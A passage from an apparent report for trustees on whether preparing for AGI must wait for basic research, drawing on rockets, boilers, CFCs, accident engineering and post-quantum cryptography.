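where ln is the natural logarithm. To stay in a low orbit, a rocket has to reach about 7.8 kilometres per second. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at about 1 kilometre per second, the rocket would have to weigh some 2,400 times as much at the start as at the end. With liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, the exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, and the ratio falls to about 6. Real rockets need more fuel than this because they also have to overcome gravity and the air.

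A careful reader of Tsiolkovsky in 1903 could have worked out that any space rocket burning chemical fuel would be mostly fuel by weight, and so could cause a very large explosion if something went wrong. That is reason enough to launch it far from towns, preferably over the sea. The basic research needed to work this out was Isaac Newton's, which was already more than two hundred years old. The first rocket to reach space, a German V-2, did so in 1944, and the first satellite followed in 1957.

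A reader of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation could not have foreseen the accident of January 1986, when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart and its crew of seven died. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The equation does not cover the properties of rubber. To prevent the accident, engineers had to know the shuttle's design, and some who did warned against the launch.

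Each of the six forms of preparation described earlier can begin at a different level:

| Form of preparation | What people need to describe first | Example from spaceflight |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up institutions | The effect | An office to handle claims for damage from falling debris |
| Deciding not to build | The function | The treaty of 1967 in which states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit |
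| Writing rules | The function for liability, the design for technical standards | The convention of 1972 that makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground |
| Building defences | Usually the principle | Launch sites with empty sea beneath the flight path |
| Training people | The principle for fire crews, the design for inspectors | Drills for fuel fires; checks of seals |
| Studying failures | The principle if a similar device exists, otherwise the design | Gunpowder rockets that burst; the *Challenger* inquiry |

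Governments wrote the treaty and the convention after the first satellites, so these aren't examples of early preparation. But neither depends on how a rocket works. A country whose rocket damages a farm has to pay, whatever fuel the rocket used.

### Wrong about the function or the effect

Governments once restricted the use of aeroplanes in war before the aeroplane existed. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by other new methods of a similar kind. The ban was still in force when the Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903. Its wording covered aeroplanes, though hardly anyone at the conference could have explained how one would stay in the air. The ban later lapsed, and when a second conference renewed it in 1907, several major powers, including Germany and France, didn't sign, and a better theory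 of flight wouldn't have changed their minds.

The diplomats had guessed the effect of aircraft better than the inventors had. Orville Wright wrote in 1917, while German aircraft were bombing London, that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. The Wrights had known the detailed design of the first aeroplane better than anyone else, but that knowledge hadn't enabled them to predict what governments would do with it.

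Early forecasts about radio were wrong about what it would be used for. Guglielmo Marconi and his customers saw it as a way to send telegrams to ships and other places that cables couldn't reach. They considered it a nuisance that anybody could listen in. Someone preparing for radio in 1900 would have worried about the privacy of telegrams, and would have had no plan for a government that wanted to address people across the country in their homes.

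MacIntyre's chapter helps explain such mistakes. He names four sources of unpredictability in human affairs: radically new concepts, decisions that people have not yet made, their efforts to outguess and mislead one another, and accident. He points out that a moderately good player can win a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg as the Confederates, although their general, Robert E. Lee, lost the real battle. The player has an advantage because he knows from the start which units will take part and how far the battlefield extends, while Lee couldn't know that he was about to fight this battle.

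All three of these remain even after the machine exists and scientists fully understand it. Scientists who find out how a machine works therefore don't learn what people will do with it. If the trustees wait for a complete theory before preparing, they will know much more about the design but possibly little more about the effects.

### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch distinguishes between prediction and prophecy in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book, prediction means a forecast with a rational basis in present knowledge, while prophecy comes from being unable to imagine future knowledge. The personal website noah's notes quotes Deutsch's rule that if new knowledge will significantly affect how something turns out, no good explanation can predict the outcome, or even its probability.

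The website's example of a prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson's 1894 remark that physicists had already found the more important fundamental laws. Quantum mechanics and relativity soon proved him wrong. According to the website, people in 1900 hadn't conceived of nuclear power even as an unlikely possibility.

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. He had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on the energy stored in radioactive atoms. Thirty-one years before Hiroshima, Wells got the weapon's function right and its effect partly right. He got the design wrong, since his bombs keep exploding for days. MacIntyre might call this foretelling, like Verne's, but Wells was relying on scientific findings, which are better grounds than a wish to fly.

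Deutsch's rule would forbid estimates made on both sides of the argument about AGI. It would rule out the equal chances that the trustees gave to their five theories. It would also rule out Bouchard's estimate that AGI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032, because its arrival depends on what researchers discover in the meantime. People who accept the rule therefore can't use AGI's improbability as a reason not to prepare.

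The rule seems too strict, though, because people can often predict an outcome without predicting the new ideas that will produce it. If you play chess against Garry Kasparov, you can be nearly certain that he will beat you without knowing which moves he will find. Deutsch might answer that chess has fixed rules and Kasparov has a long record of wins, while inventors have neither fixed rules nor a record with what they are about to invent. That answer is fair for most questions about a distant technology, but it is weaker where known physics sets a limit, as it did for the weight of fuel in a space rocket.

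Nor does Deutsch tell people to ignore future technologies. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he called geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, essential and unavoidable, and complained that people were delaying it. He could defend "unavoidable" as a conclusion from what physicists know about carbon dioxide rather than a prophecy. He also told Horgan that all evils are due to lack of knowledge. That does not necessarily favor funding basic research first, because knowledge includes practical knowledge, such as how to evacuate a building.

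### Speculation that crowds out the present

Popper allowed predictions of the form "if this happens, then that will follow". The philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised how people use such predictions. In his account, a writer begins by saying that a technology might be possible, drops the "if" partway through the sentence, and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. His most extreme example concerns ageing. It is legitimate to say "If we could ever stop people from ageing, we'd have to ask whether refusing to do so was like murder", but this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

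He was writing about nanotechnology and plans to enhance the human body, and he made two points that also apply to the trustees. The first is that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening. While ethicists debated machines that read minds, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to change patients' movements and moods. The second is that people can't build many of the things that the laws of nature allow. He objected to Nick Bostrom's argument that human-level AI within fifty years deserves consideration because nobody can be sure it won't happen.

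Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. They didn't have to assume any scientific breakthrough.

One of Nordmann's examples shows how carelessly people can make a forecast. The draft minutes of a workshop recorded that paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer link at 40 bits a minute, which Nordmann counts as five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, the links might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. That date fits neither steady yearly gains nor exponential growth. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year from 2006, patients would have been spelling about four words a minute in 2020, whereas multiplying it by the same factor each year would have matched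 ordinary conversation by about 2013.

The links did not arrive by the predicted date. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at roughly 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implants picked up signals for moving the mouth and throat, not thoughts, so Nordmann was right to insist on the difference. But he also called it a speculative worry that machines might act increasingly on their own and lawyers would have to decide who was responsible. Companies now sell software that acts on its own, and the people who first raised the question of responsibility weren't wasting their time.

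Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, gives a moderate reply to Nordmann. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies as long as writers make clear how much is known, but that they should call it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. This would keep the "if" from disappearing, because writers would have to say whether a technology was a working prototype, a plausible extension of current research or merely compatible with physics.

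The best reply to the objection that attention is scarce is that we should compare possible harms by how bad they would be and how hard they would be to prevent later, as well as by how likely they are. An unlikely disaster can deserve some attention even when a minor problem is more likely. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because by then a technology may be too well established to change, which is one half of a dilemma described by the sociologist David Collingridge. Nordmann could reply that everyone who warns of a catastrophe claims it would be terrible and irreversible. That is a good reason to ask for support beyond the claim, such as a physical limit or a similar device that has already done damage.

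### What the trustees can describe

The trustees can't write a parts list for their machine or tell an inspector which seal to check. They also can't honestly give a date for its arrival if the date depends on discoveries nobody has made. Popper and MacIntyre support Bouchard on these points. Her first premise, that the remedy depends on the correct theory, is true of any remedy that has to fit the design.

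But the trustees can describe the machine by its function and some of its possible effects, or they wouldn't be afraid of it. MacIntyre's argument best fits inventions that nobody has thought of, and no foundation's trustees are worried about those. A description by function is enough for a rule about who pays for damage, or for an agreement on who may order a prototype to be switched off. It may still be the wrong description, as it was with radio, so the trustees would do well to choose rules they can change.

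## Making a technology work and preventing the harm it does

Suppose the trustees wait, the theorists find out how the machine works, and engineers then build one that does exactly what its designers intended. It may still do a great deal of harm if the designers asked for the wrong thing or overlooked a side effect. Engineers who study accidents have good reasons to doubt that understanding a machine well enough to make it work is also enough to keep it safe, though people who equate preparation with research on the technology tend to assume it is.

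### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system can be safe or reliable without being both. She rejects the belief, held by many engineers, that a system gets safer as its parts get more reliable. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as any event with an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

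Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. As it came down, it unfolded its landing legs, and the movement produced spurious signals in the sensors that were there to detect the ground. Such noise was normal and the engineers expected it. But the people who wrote the software had been told that a signal from the legs meant that the craft had landed. The program therefore shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed. (Investigators had no data from the descent, so this is the most likely explanation rather than a proven one.)

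The legs and the software both did what their specifications required, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. More dependable software would not have saved the lander, because it would still have switched off the engines. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly objects to the phrase "AI safety" because he thinks it treats AI as a whole system when it is only a component of one.

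Leveson's other example is a chemical plant that makes its product year after year while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. The plant is reliable but unsafe, whereas the lander as a whole arguably wasn't reliable, since it was supposed to land. Leveson separates a system's requirements, which come from its purpose, from the constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. The plant meets its requirement to make chemicals but violates the constraint that it not poison anybody.

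Making a technology work can conflict with preventing the harm it does. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse. Leveson points out that the surest way to keep a nuclear bomb from going off by accident is not to build it. The devices that best prevent such accidents also make the bomb less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

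Finding out which safety constraints a new device needs takes work, even if we treat safety as part of reliability by writing those constraints into the specification. If a plant's specified job is "make chemicals without poisoning the neighbours", then a leaking plant is unreliable by definition. But an engineer can only specify a constraint that someone has thought of, and identifying these constraints is a large part of what this report has been calling safety work.

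### Bridges that stay up

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most popular AI textbook, thinks it is a mistake to treat safety as a separate subject. On a conference slide, Russell (2017) observed that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that the bridges don't fall down. On a later slide, Russell (2019) wrote that what people call AI safety is just AI.

The argument behind the remark is strong. A bridge has to carry people over a river in all the weather it is likely to meet, so someone whose bridges collapse in storms doesn't know how to design bridges. Safety is part of bridge design, not a second subject. Likewise, people want an AI system to do what they ask, so a system that does something else doesn't work, and it would be wrong to describe it as a working system with a safety problem.

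Pushmeet Kohli, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, holds much the same view. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, he thinks that making AI robust and reliable is part of building it, just as making sure a bridge will stand is part of building a bridge. One of his methods is to build an "adversary", a program that searches for the inputs on which a system fails worst, so that the company can find rare failures before releasing the system. Anyone who wants the system to work would want to know about those failures. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, later summed up Kohli's position in a conversation reproduced in Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. He said that these problems come up throughout the development of AI, which blurs the line between safety research and other research.

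The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, quoted Russell as saying in 2014 that getting AI to share human values is an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research. The comparison is a good one. In many fusion experiments, magnets hold an extremely hot gas away from the vessel walls. If the gas touches the walls, it cools and the reaction stops, so such a device can't produce useful power without containment.

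In ordinary nuclear power stations, "containment" means something else. Most of them have a containment building, a thick shell of concrete and steel that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. It does not help produce electricity. Soviet engineers built the Chernobyl reactors without a full shell of this kind, and the station supplied power for years before one reactor exploded in 1986.

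So we can ask whether a device would stop working without a given safety measure, as a fusion reactor would without its magnets. Some alignment work is necessary in this way. On the same slides as the bridge remark, Russell imagined the headline "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner". Nobody would buy that robot, so its makers would have to teach it something about what people value before they could sell it. But a robot that helps its owner cheat the neighbours works well for its owner, so preventing the cheating isn't necessary to make the robot work.

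The bridge remark is also a little unfair to civil engineering, which does employ people to stop bridges from falling down. In December 1967, the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed and killed 46 people because a small crack had grown in one of the steel bars that held it up. The United States then set national standards for inspecting bridges. The inspectors who apply these standards look for damage that can develop after a bridge is built, and they do no design work.

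Even if Russell is right, he has shown only that safety is part of engineering. Designing a bridge that stays up is experimental development in the OECD's terms, so his remark doesn't support the claim that safety work is the same as basic research. In 2014 he recommended that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. He wouldn't have needed to recommend this if AI researchers were already doing it as part of trying to understand intelligence.

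### Four kinds of harm

The bridge remark is about collapse, but a bridge can do harm in at least four ways, three of which don't involve collapse.

| Kind of harm | With a bridge | Would research on the device reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The device fails | It collapses in a storm | Usually, if the researchers test it under the conditions it will meet |
| It works but damages something outside it | Its piers redirect the current, which washes away a farmer's field | In part. Researchers can learn what the device gives off or alters, but other sciences have to explain what that does elsewhere |
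| People misuse it | An invading army drives across | It can show what people could do with the device, but seldom who will want to |
| Its spread changes society | Ferry towns empty, and people move far from their work | Hardly at all, because one bridge tells you little about a country with thousands |

During the Cold War, the Swiss army kept explosives inside many of the country's bridges so that it could destroy them in an invasion. Research on how to make bridges stand would not have led anyone to this precaution, which made the bridges slightly less reliable because the explosives could go off by accident.

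The kinds of harm also differ in who has a reason to prevent them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has worked on quantum computing, argues that companies provide a good deal of safety without being forced to, because customers don't want toasters that electrocute them. He says in *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) that this works well when an accident harms customers immediately and they can see what caused it. It works badly when the harm is slow, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties, as when a factory pollutes a river. If he is right, people who are only trying to make a device work and sell it will deal with most failures but neglect much of the damage outside it and the changes to society.

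Nielsen is less hopeful about misuse. He thinks a deep enough understanding of nature can always be used for good or ill, because someone who learns to control a thing can generally use that control for either. Research on the device then both reveals the danger and adds to it, and AI companies have sometimes withheld working models for this reason. Nielsen compares trying to build a safe AI system to trying to make matches safe. Societies deal with fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings, with fire codes, better materials and alarms. The United States spent more than 300 billion dollars on this in 2014.

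But chemists did make matches safer. Some of the chemicals a safety match needs to light are on the side of the box, so it rarely lights by accident, and makers eventually gave up the white phosphorus that had rotted match workers' jaws. These changes reduced accidents and harm to people other than the user, but did nothing about arson. Nielsen's comparison is therefore a good argument about misuse but a poor one about accidents and harm to others.

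The disagreement over whether AI safety is a separate subject is partly about which of the four kinds to count. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares two definitions of the field. If AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI, it includes work on misinformation, loss of privacy and economic harm. If it is a branch of safety engineering, some of that work falls outside it. Russell's remark about bridges will convince people who have only failures in mind, but people who worry about the spread of AI through the economy will doubt that it is relevant.

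### Steam boilers

Boilers are the best historical case for the view that safety has to wait for science. High-pressure steam engines transformed industry and transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, but their boilers kept exploding. Leveson writes that engineers quickly learned a lot about heat and about steam in the cylinder, but understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion affected it, and why it burst. They tried safety devices, which she says failed because nobody fully understood what was happening inside the boiler. Scientists worked out the dynamics of steam generation only well after the middle of the century.

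In the United States, the worst boiler explosions happened on passenger steamboats. After one on the *Helen McGregor* killed dozens of people at Memphis, the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, formed a committee in 1830 to find out why boilers exploded. Congress had asked the Treasury to look into the same question, and Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham agreed to pay for experiments. Historians often describe this as the federal government's first grant for experimental research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of physics and chemistry, chaired the committee.

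There were many theories about why boilers exploded. Some people thought that red-hot iron split the steam into its elements, which then exploded as gas. The inventor Jacob Perkins believed that steam could become far hotter than the water below it, and that if water splashed up into this steam, it would turn to vapour all at once and burst the boiler. Others thought that a slow rise in pressure could only open a seam and let the steam leak out, so a violent explosion must have a sudden cause.

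Bache and his colleagues built a small boiler with thick glass windows and saw that the water foamed up when they opened a valve. Steamboat engineers checked the water level by opening small taps in the side of the boiler, and foam could come out of a tap above the true level. An engineer might therefore believe he had plenty of water while bare metal was overheating.

The committee found no sign that explosive gas was to blame. When its members sprayed water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, though Perkins had expected it to rise. By modern figures, a kilogram of steam releases about 200 kilojoules when it cools by 100 degrees, whereas boiling away a kilogram of water already at boiling point takes about 2,260 kilojoules. Steam that cools this much can therefore produce less than a tenth of its own weight in new steam, and the cooling lowers the pressure more than the new steam raises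 it. But water on red-hot metal could raise the pressure fast, so the committee still considered it a danger.

The members also heated closed boilers until they burst. The explosions were violent even though the pressure had risen gradually, which disproved the idea that violent explosions must have a sudden cause.

The committee also tested safety devices. French law required boilers to have plates made of an alloy that would melt and let the steam out if the boiler got too hot. Under pressure, the parts of the alloy that melted first were squeezed out, and what remained had a higher melting point, so the plate could fail to melt at the temperature its makers had promised. Leveson describes this kind of failure, in which a safety device fails because its makers didn't understand it. But the committee found the fault by testing the plate, without a general theory of steam.

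Research intended to improve steam engines would have gone differently. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published the most important basic work on the subject in 1824, when he asked how much work anyone could get from heat. In the form that later physicists gave his answer, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

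with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the cold side is at 40 °C, raising the steam from 120 °C to 180 °C raises this limit from about 20 per cent to about 31 per cent. But steam at 120 °C in contact with boiling water presses outwards with about two atmospheres, and at 180 °C with about ten. Since the air outside pushes back with one, the boiler wall has to withstand nine times as much as before.

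Whether it can do so depends on another formula. In a thin cylindrical boiler,

stress in the wall = excess pressure × radius ÷ thickness of the wall.

If rust eats away two-thirds of the thickness of the boiler wall, the stress triples, and the boiler may burst at a pressure it has held for years. An engineer who wanted more power from each ton of coal had a reason to study the first formula and raise the pressure, but a passenger had more reason to care about the second formula and the rust.

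The two kinds of research did overlap. The committee made a long series of measurements of the strength of iron and copper at different temperatures, which would have been useful to anyone designing a better engine. But nobody trying to improve engines would have studied how a melting plate fails or deliberately blown up boilers. Apart from some of the work on the strength of metals, people with different aims would have chosen different experiments, so the boiler work counts against the claim that preparing for a technology is the same activity as basic research on it.

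The committee reported in 1836 and recommended regular inspections and tests. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, which required inspections but didn't specify what inspectors had to test. By the end of 1848, explosions on American steamboats had killed about 2,500 people, according to an official count. Congress didn't pass a strict law until 1852. That law limited boiler pressures, required inspectors to test boilers with water at more than their working pressure, and required engineers to have licences.

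The water test is a precaution that works under many theories of why boilers fail. An inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps in more until the pressure is well above what the steam will reach. A weak boiler leaks or splits, but it doesn't explode, because water hardly compresses. The inspector doesn't need to know whether rust, bad rivets or poor iron made the boiler weak. The test doesn't prevent a crew from letting the water run low, which is one reason for the licences.

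Deaths from steamboat explosions fell after 1852, while boilers in factories and on railways, which the law didn't cover, kept exploding. The comparison is imperfect because there were also more of these other boilers every year. If Leveson's dates are right, the law took effect before scientists understood how boilers generate steam. The history of boilers supports part of the dependence claim. People needed experiments to discard false theories and to find out that some safety devices didn't work, but they could save many lives without the complete theory. A lack of science also didn't cause the sixteen-year delay between the committee's report and the strict law.

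### A refrigerant that was safe in the kitchen

Early refrigerators could poison people. They worked by boiling and condensing a fluid, usually ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all toxic and in some cases flammable. In 1928 General Motors, which owned Frigidaire, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find a better one. He and his colleagues chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that was neither flammable nor toxic in ordinary use. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

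This was safety work, and by most standards it was good. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which draws on Leveson's ideas, recommends removing a hazard altogether rather than adding backup parts, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, as Midgley did. CFCs spread from refrigerators to air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and for more than forty years hardly anyone had a reason to worry about them.

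In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured tiny amounts of a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, using a sensitive detector he had invented. He wanted to use the gas to trace the movement of air, and he and his co-authors wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. In 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, set out to find out. Rowland's money came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was supporting his work on radioactive atoms.

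They found that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. The gas doesn't dissolve in rain or react with much, which is also why it is safe to breathe. So it drifts upwards for years until it reaches the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields life on the ground from most of that light:

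Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. A single atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it. Molina and Rowland published this in 1974 and won a share of a Nobel Prize for it in 1995.

They also saw that the damage would come late. The commonest refrigerant of this type lasts about 100 years in the air. If factories release the same quantity every year, the amount in the air after *t* years is

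yearly release × 100 × (1 − e^(−*t*/100)).

After 20 years of use, the air would hold 18 years' worth of releases, and if use continued, it would eventually hold 100 years' worth. People who waited those 20 years to see how much harm the gas did would have seen less than a fifth of the amount that would eventually accumulate. If they then stopped releasing it, half of the gas already in the air would still be there some 70 years later.

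No amount of research on refrigerators would have revealed any of this. An engineer could have known the refrigerant's boiling point, its pressure at every temperature and how it behaved in every pipe and valve, and still had no reason to think about the stratosphere. If the trustees had existed in 1928, feared the new refrigerants and followed the adviser's plan, they would have given their money to people who studied cooling.

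The case supports the dependence claim, since nobody could have identified the threat without chemistry. But the chemistry was about the atmosphere, and most of it had nothing to do with the device. Some of the knowledge that exposed the danger of CFCs also came from safety work rather than basic research in the strict sense. Other scientists were studying how ozone breaks down because they feared that exhaust from supersonic airliners and the space shuttle would destroy it.

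This is awkward for anyone who wants to put basic research first, because in 1928 nobody could have said that the relevant field was the chemistry of the stratosphere. A funder could have supported all of science, which is expensive. It could also have paid someone to ask where each new chemical planned for large-scale production would go after use. The chemists of 1928 might not have found the answer, since they lacked Lovelock's detector and much of the atmospheric chemistry. But they knew that the gas was very stable, so someone who asked the question could have seen that it would accumulate, which would have been a reason to keep looking.

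Governments acted before the theory was complete. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. The calculations of 1974 had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, while scientists were still in Antarctica investigating the cause of the hole. They later tightened the limits as the evidence improved.

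### Which mistakes more knowledge would cure

The refrigerant case suggests that harm comes from ignorance and that research is therefore the remedy. But in his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why people's purposeful actions have results they didn't foresee, and ignorance was only one of them.

More research does remedy ignorance, but it takes time and energy. Merton pointed out that both are limited, so it can be sensible to act before you have found out everything you could. Midgley's employers could have paid for decades of atmospheric research before selling a refrigerator, but in the meantime people would have gone on breathing sulphur dioxide.

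Merton's second cause is error, and his main example is habit. People assume that a method that worked before will work again, and don't notice that the circumstances have changed. The chemists who tested CFCs checked whether they were poisonous or flammable because those were the hazards of older refrigerants. Knowledge can correct this kind of error, but only if somebody thinks to check, and a scientist who knows the subject well may be the least likely to check. Lovelock, for example, knew more than anyone about how much CFC was in the air, but thought it was harmless.

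Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" is harder to cure. He meant that people can want the first result of an action so much that they don't consider the others. Midgley's career includes an example of this too. In 1921, seven years before he worked on refrigerants, he discovered that a compound of lead stops petrol engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead is poisonous, and Midgley himself fell ill from it. In 1924 several workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. The companies went on selling leaded petrol, and American drivers could buy it for their cars until the 1990s. Scientists had to discover that CFCs were harmful, but people knew from the start that lead was poisonous, and more research mainly helped to show how widespread the harm was.

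The steamboats are partly an example of this too. Owners and captains wanted speed, and some engineers held down the safety valves to get it. Congress already had a report but took sixteen years to act on it properly.

Merton's fourth cause is basic values, which lead some people to do what they believe is right and refuse to weigh the consequences. His example was the Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and so built up wealth that later undermined their frugality. A scientist who thinks it is always right to pursue knowledge would likewise hardly be influenced by a study of what that knowledge might lead to.

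The last cause is that a public prediction can change what people do, and so prevent itself from coming true. Merton thought that Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which slowed the developments Marx had predicted. More knowledge can't prevent this, because publishing the forecast changes how people act.

People preparing against a danger usually want their forecasts to prompt action that keeps them from coming true. Researchers led by NASA scientists calculated in 2009 that if the use of CFCs had kept growing, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. That now looks very unlikely, because governments took the warnings seriously. Successful preparation can be hard to recognise, because someone who looked only at the damage since 1974 might conclude that Molina and Rowland had been worrying about nothing.

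## Post-quantum cryptography, a defence built before the machine

Cryptographers have designed, attacked and begun to install a defence against large quantum computers, which would break much of today's encryption, before anyone has built one. By contrast, people used steam boilers and CFCs for decades before anyone put proper protections in place. Fodor said he knew of no significant technology that people had made safe before they developed it, so the cryptographers' work tests his claim as well as Bouchard's.

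### What the machine would break

Two computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret even if somebody is listening to everything they send. They do it with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods still in use, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it.

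In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has 617 digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack with ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 165 million years to do that many.

The mathematician Peter Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, first presented in 1994, found a much faster way for a quantum computer. He turned the problem of finding the primes into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example:

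1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Raise 7 to higher and higher powers, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on. They repeat every 4 steps, so the period is 4.
3. Since 7^4 leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide 7^4 − 1, which equals (7^2 − 1)(7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50.
4. 15 doesn't divide 48 or 50 on its own, so each of them must contain one of its factors. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

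The trick fails if the period is odd or if the number being factored divides the second bracket. You then pick another starting number. When the number being factored is a product of two different odd primes, at least half of the possible starting numbers work.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, because the remainders for a 617-digit number may not repeat until after a number of steps that is itself hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer stores numbers in qubits, which can be in a blend of 0 and 1. To factor 15, Shor's method uses a blend of 256 powers, and the machine calculates all their remainders together. Reading the result at this point would give only one random remainder, so the machine first performs a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels out the readings that don't fit the period.

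In this example, the only readings left are 0, 64, 128 and 192, the multiples of 256 ÷ 4. If the machine shows 64 or 192, an ordinary computer simplifies 64/256 to 1/4 or 192/256 to 3/4 and takes the period, 4, from the denominator. After a 0 or a 128, the user may have to run the machine again.

Shor's paper also covers discrete logarithms, which several other public-key methods rely on, including the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects much of today's internet traffic. He wrote it when, in his words, "nobody knows how to build a quantum computer".

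### A lock made of slightly wrong equations

A replacement for RSA must be based on a problem that quantum computers can't solve quickly either. The leading candidates use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. These schemes are easier to understand from the equations than from the grid.

Suppose your secret is a pair of numbers, *x* = 12 and *y* = 31. You publish some equations about them, keeping only remainders after division by 97, and you make each answer slightly wrong on purpose:

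5*x* + 8*y* ≈ 18

20*x* + 3*y* ≈ 41

11*x* + 40*y* ≈ 15

The true answers are 17, 42 and 14. Someone who wants to send you a 0 or a 1 picks a few of the equations and adds them up. Adding the first and third gives 16*x* + 48*y* ≈ 33. To send a 0, they send that equation unchanged. To send a 1, they add 48, about half of 97, to the answer and send 16*x* + 48*y* ≈ 81. You know *x* and *y*, so you can work out that the true answer is 31. Subtracting 31 from 81 gives 50, which is close to 48, so the message was 1. If the message had been 0, you would have got 2.

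An eavesdropper could find *x* and *y* with school algebra given the true answers, or by trying every pair without them. But the errors grow each time you multiply one equation and subtract it from another, and with hundreds of unknowns they hide the secret. Finding it is like finding the grid point closest to a given spot in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but cryptographers trust that it is because many of them have looked for a shortcut, for both ordinary and quantum computers, and haven't found one that works at the sizes people use.

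None of this requires quantum hardware. The new methods run on existing phones and laptops. Cryptographers test them against ordinary attacks by trying to break them, usually starting with small versions. For quantum attacks, they work out on paper how many steps a quantum computer would take, as Shor did with RSA.

Some of the defences are older than the threat. Robert McEliece proposed an encryption method based on error-correcting codes in 1978, sixteen years before Shor's algorithm, and nobody has found a fast quantum attack on it. He invented the method without needing quantum theory, although people needed that theory to see why they might prefer his method to RSA.

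### Eight years of attacks

In December 2016, NIST, which also sets American encryption standards, asked cryptographers around the world for replacements. It received 82 proposals from groups in 25 countries, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026). NIST published the 69 that were complete and invited everyone to attack them. Cryptographers broke some within weeks. NIST cut the list to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, and in July 2022 it chose four to standardize.

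NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, both use lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, makes signatures with hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup in case someone breaks ML-KEM. It is still looking for more signature methods, and nine candidates advanced to a third round in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

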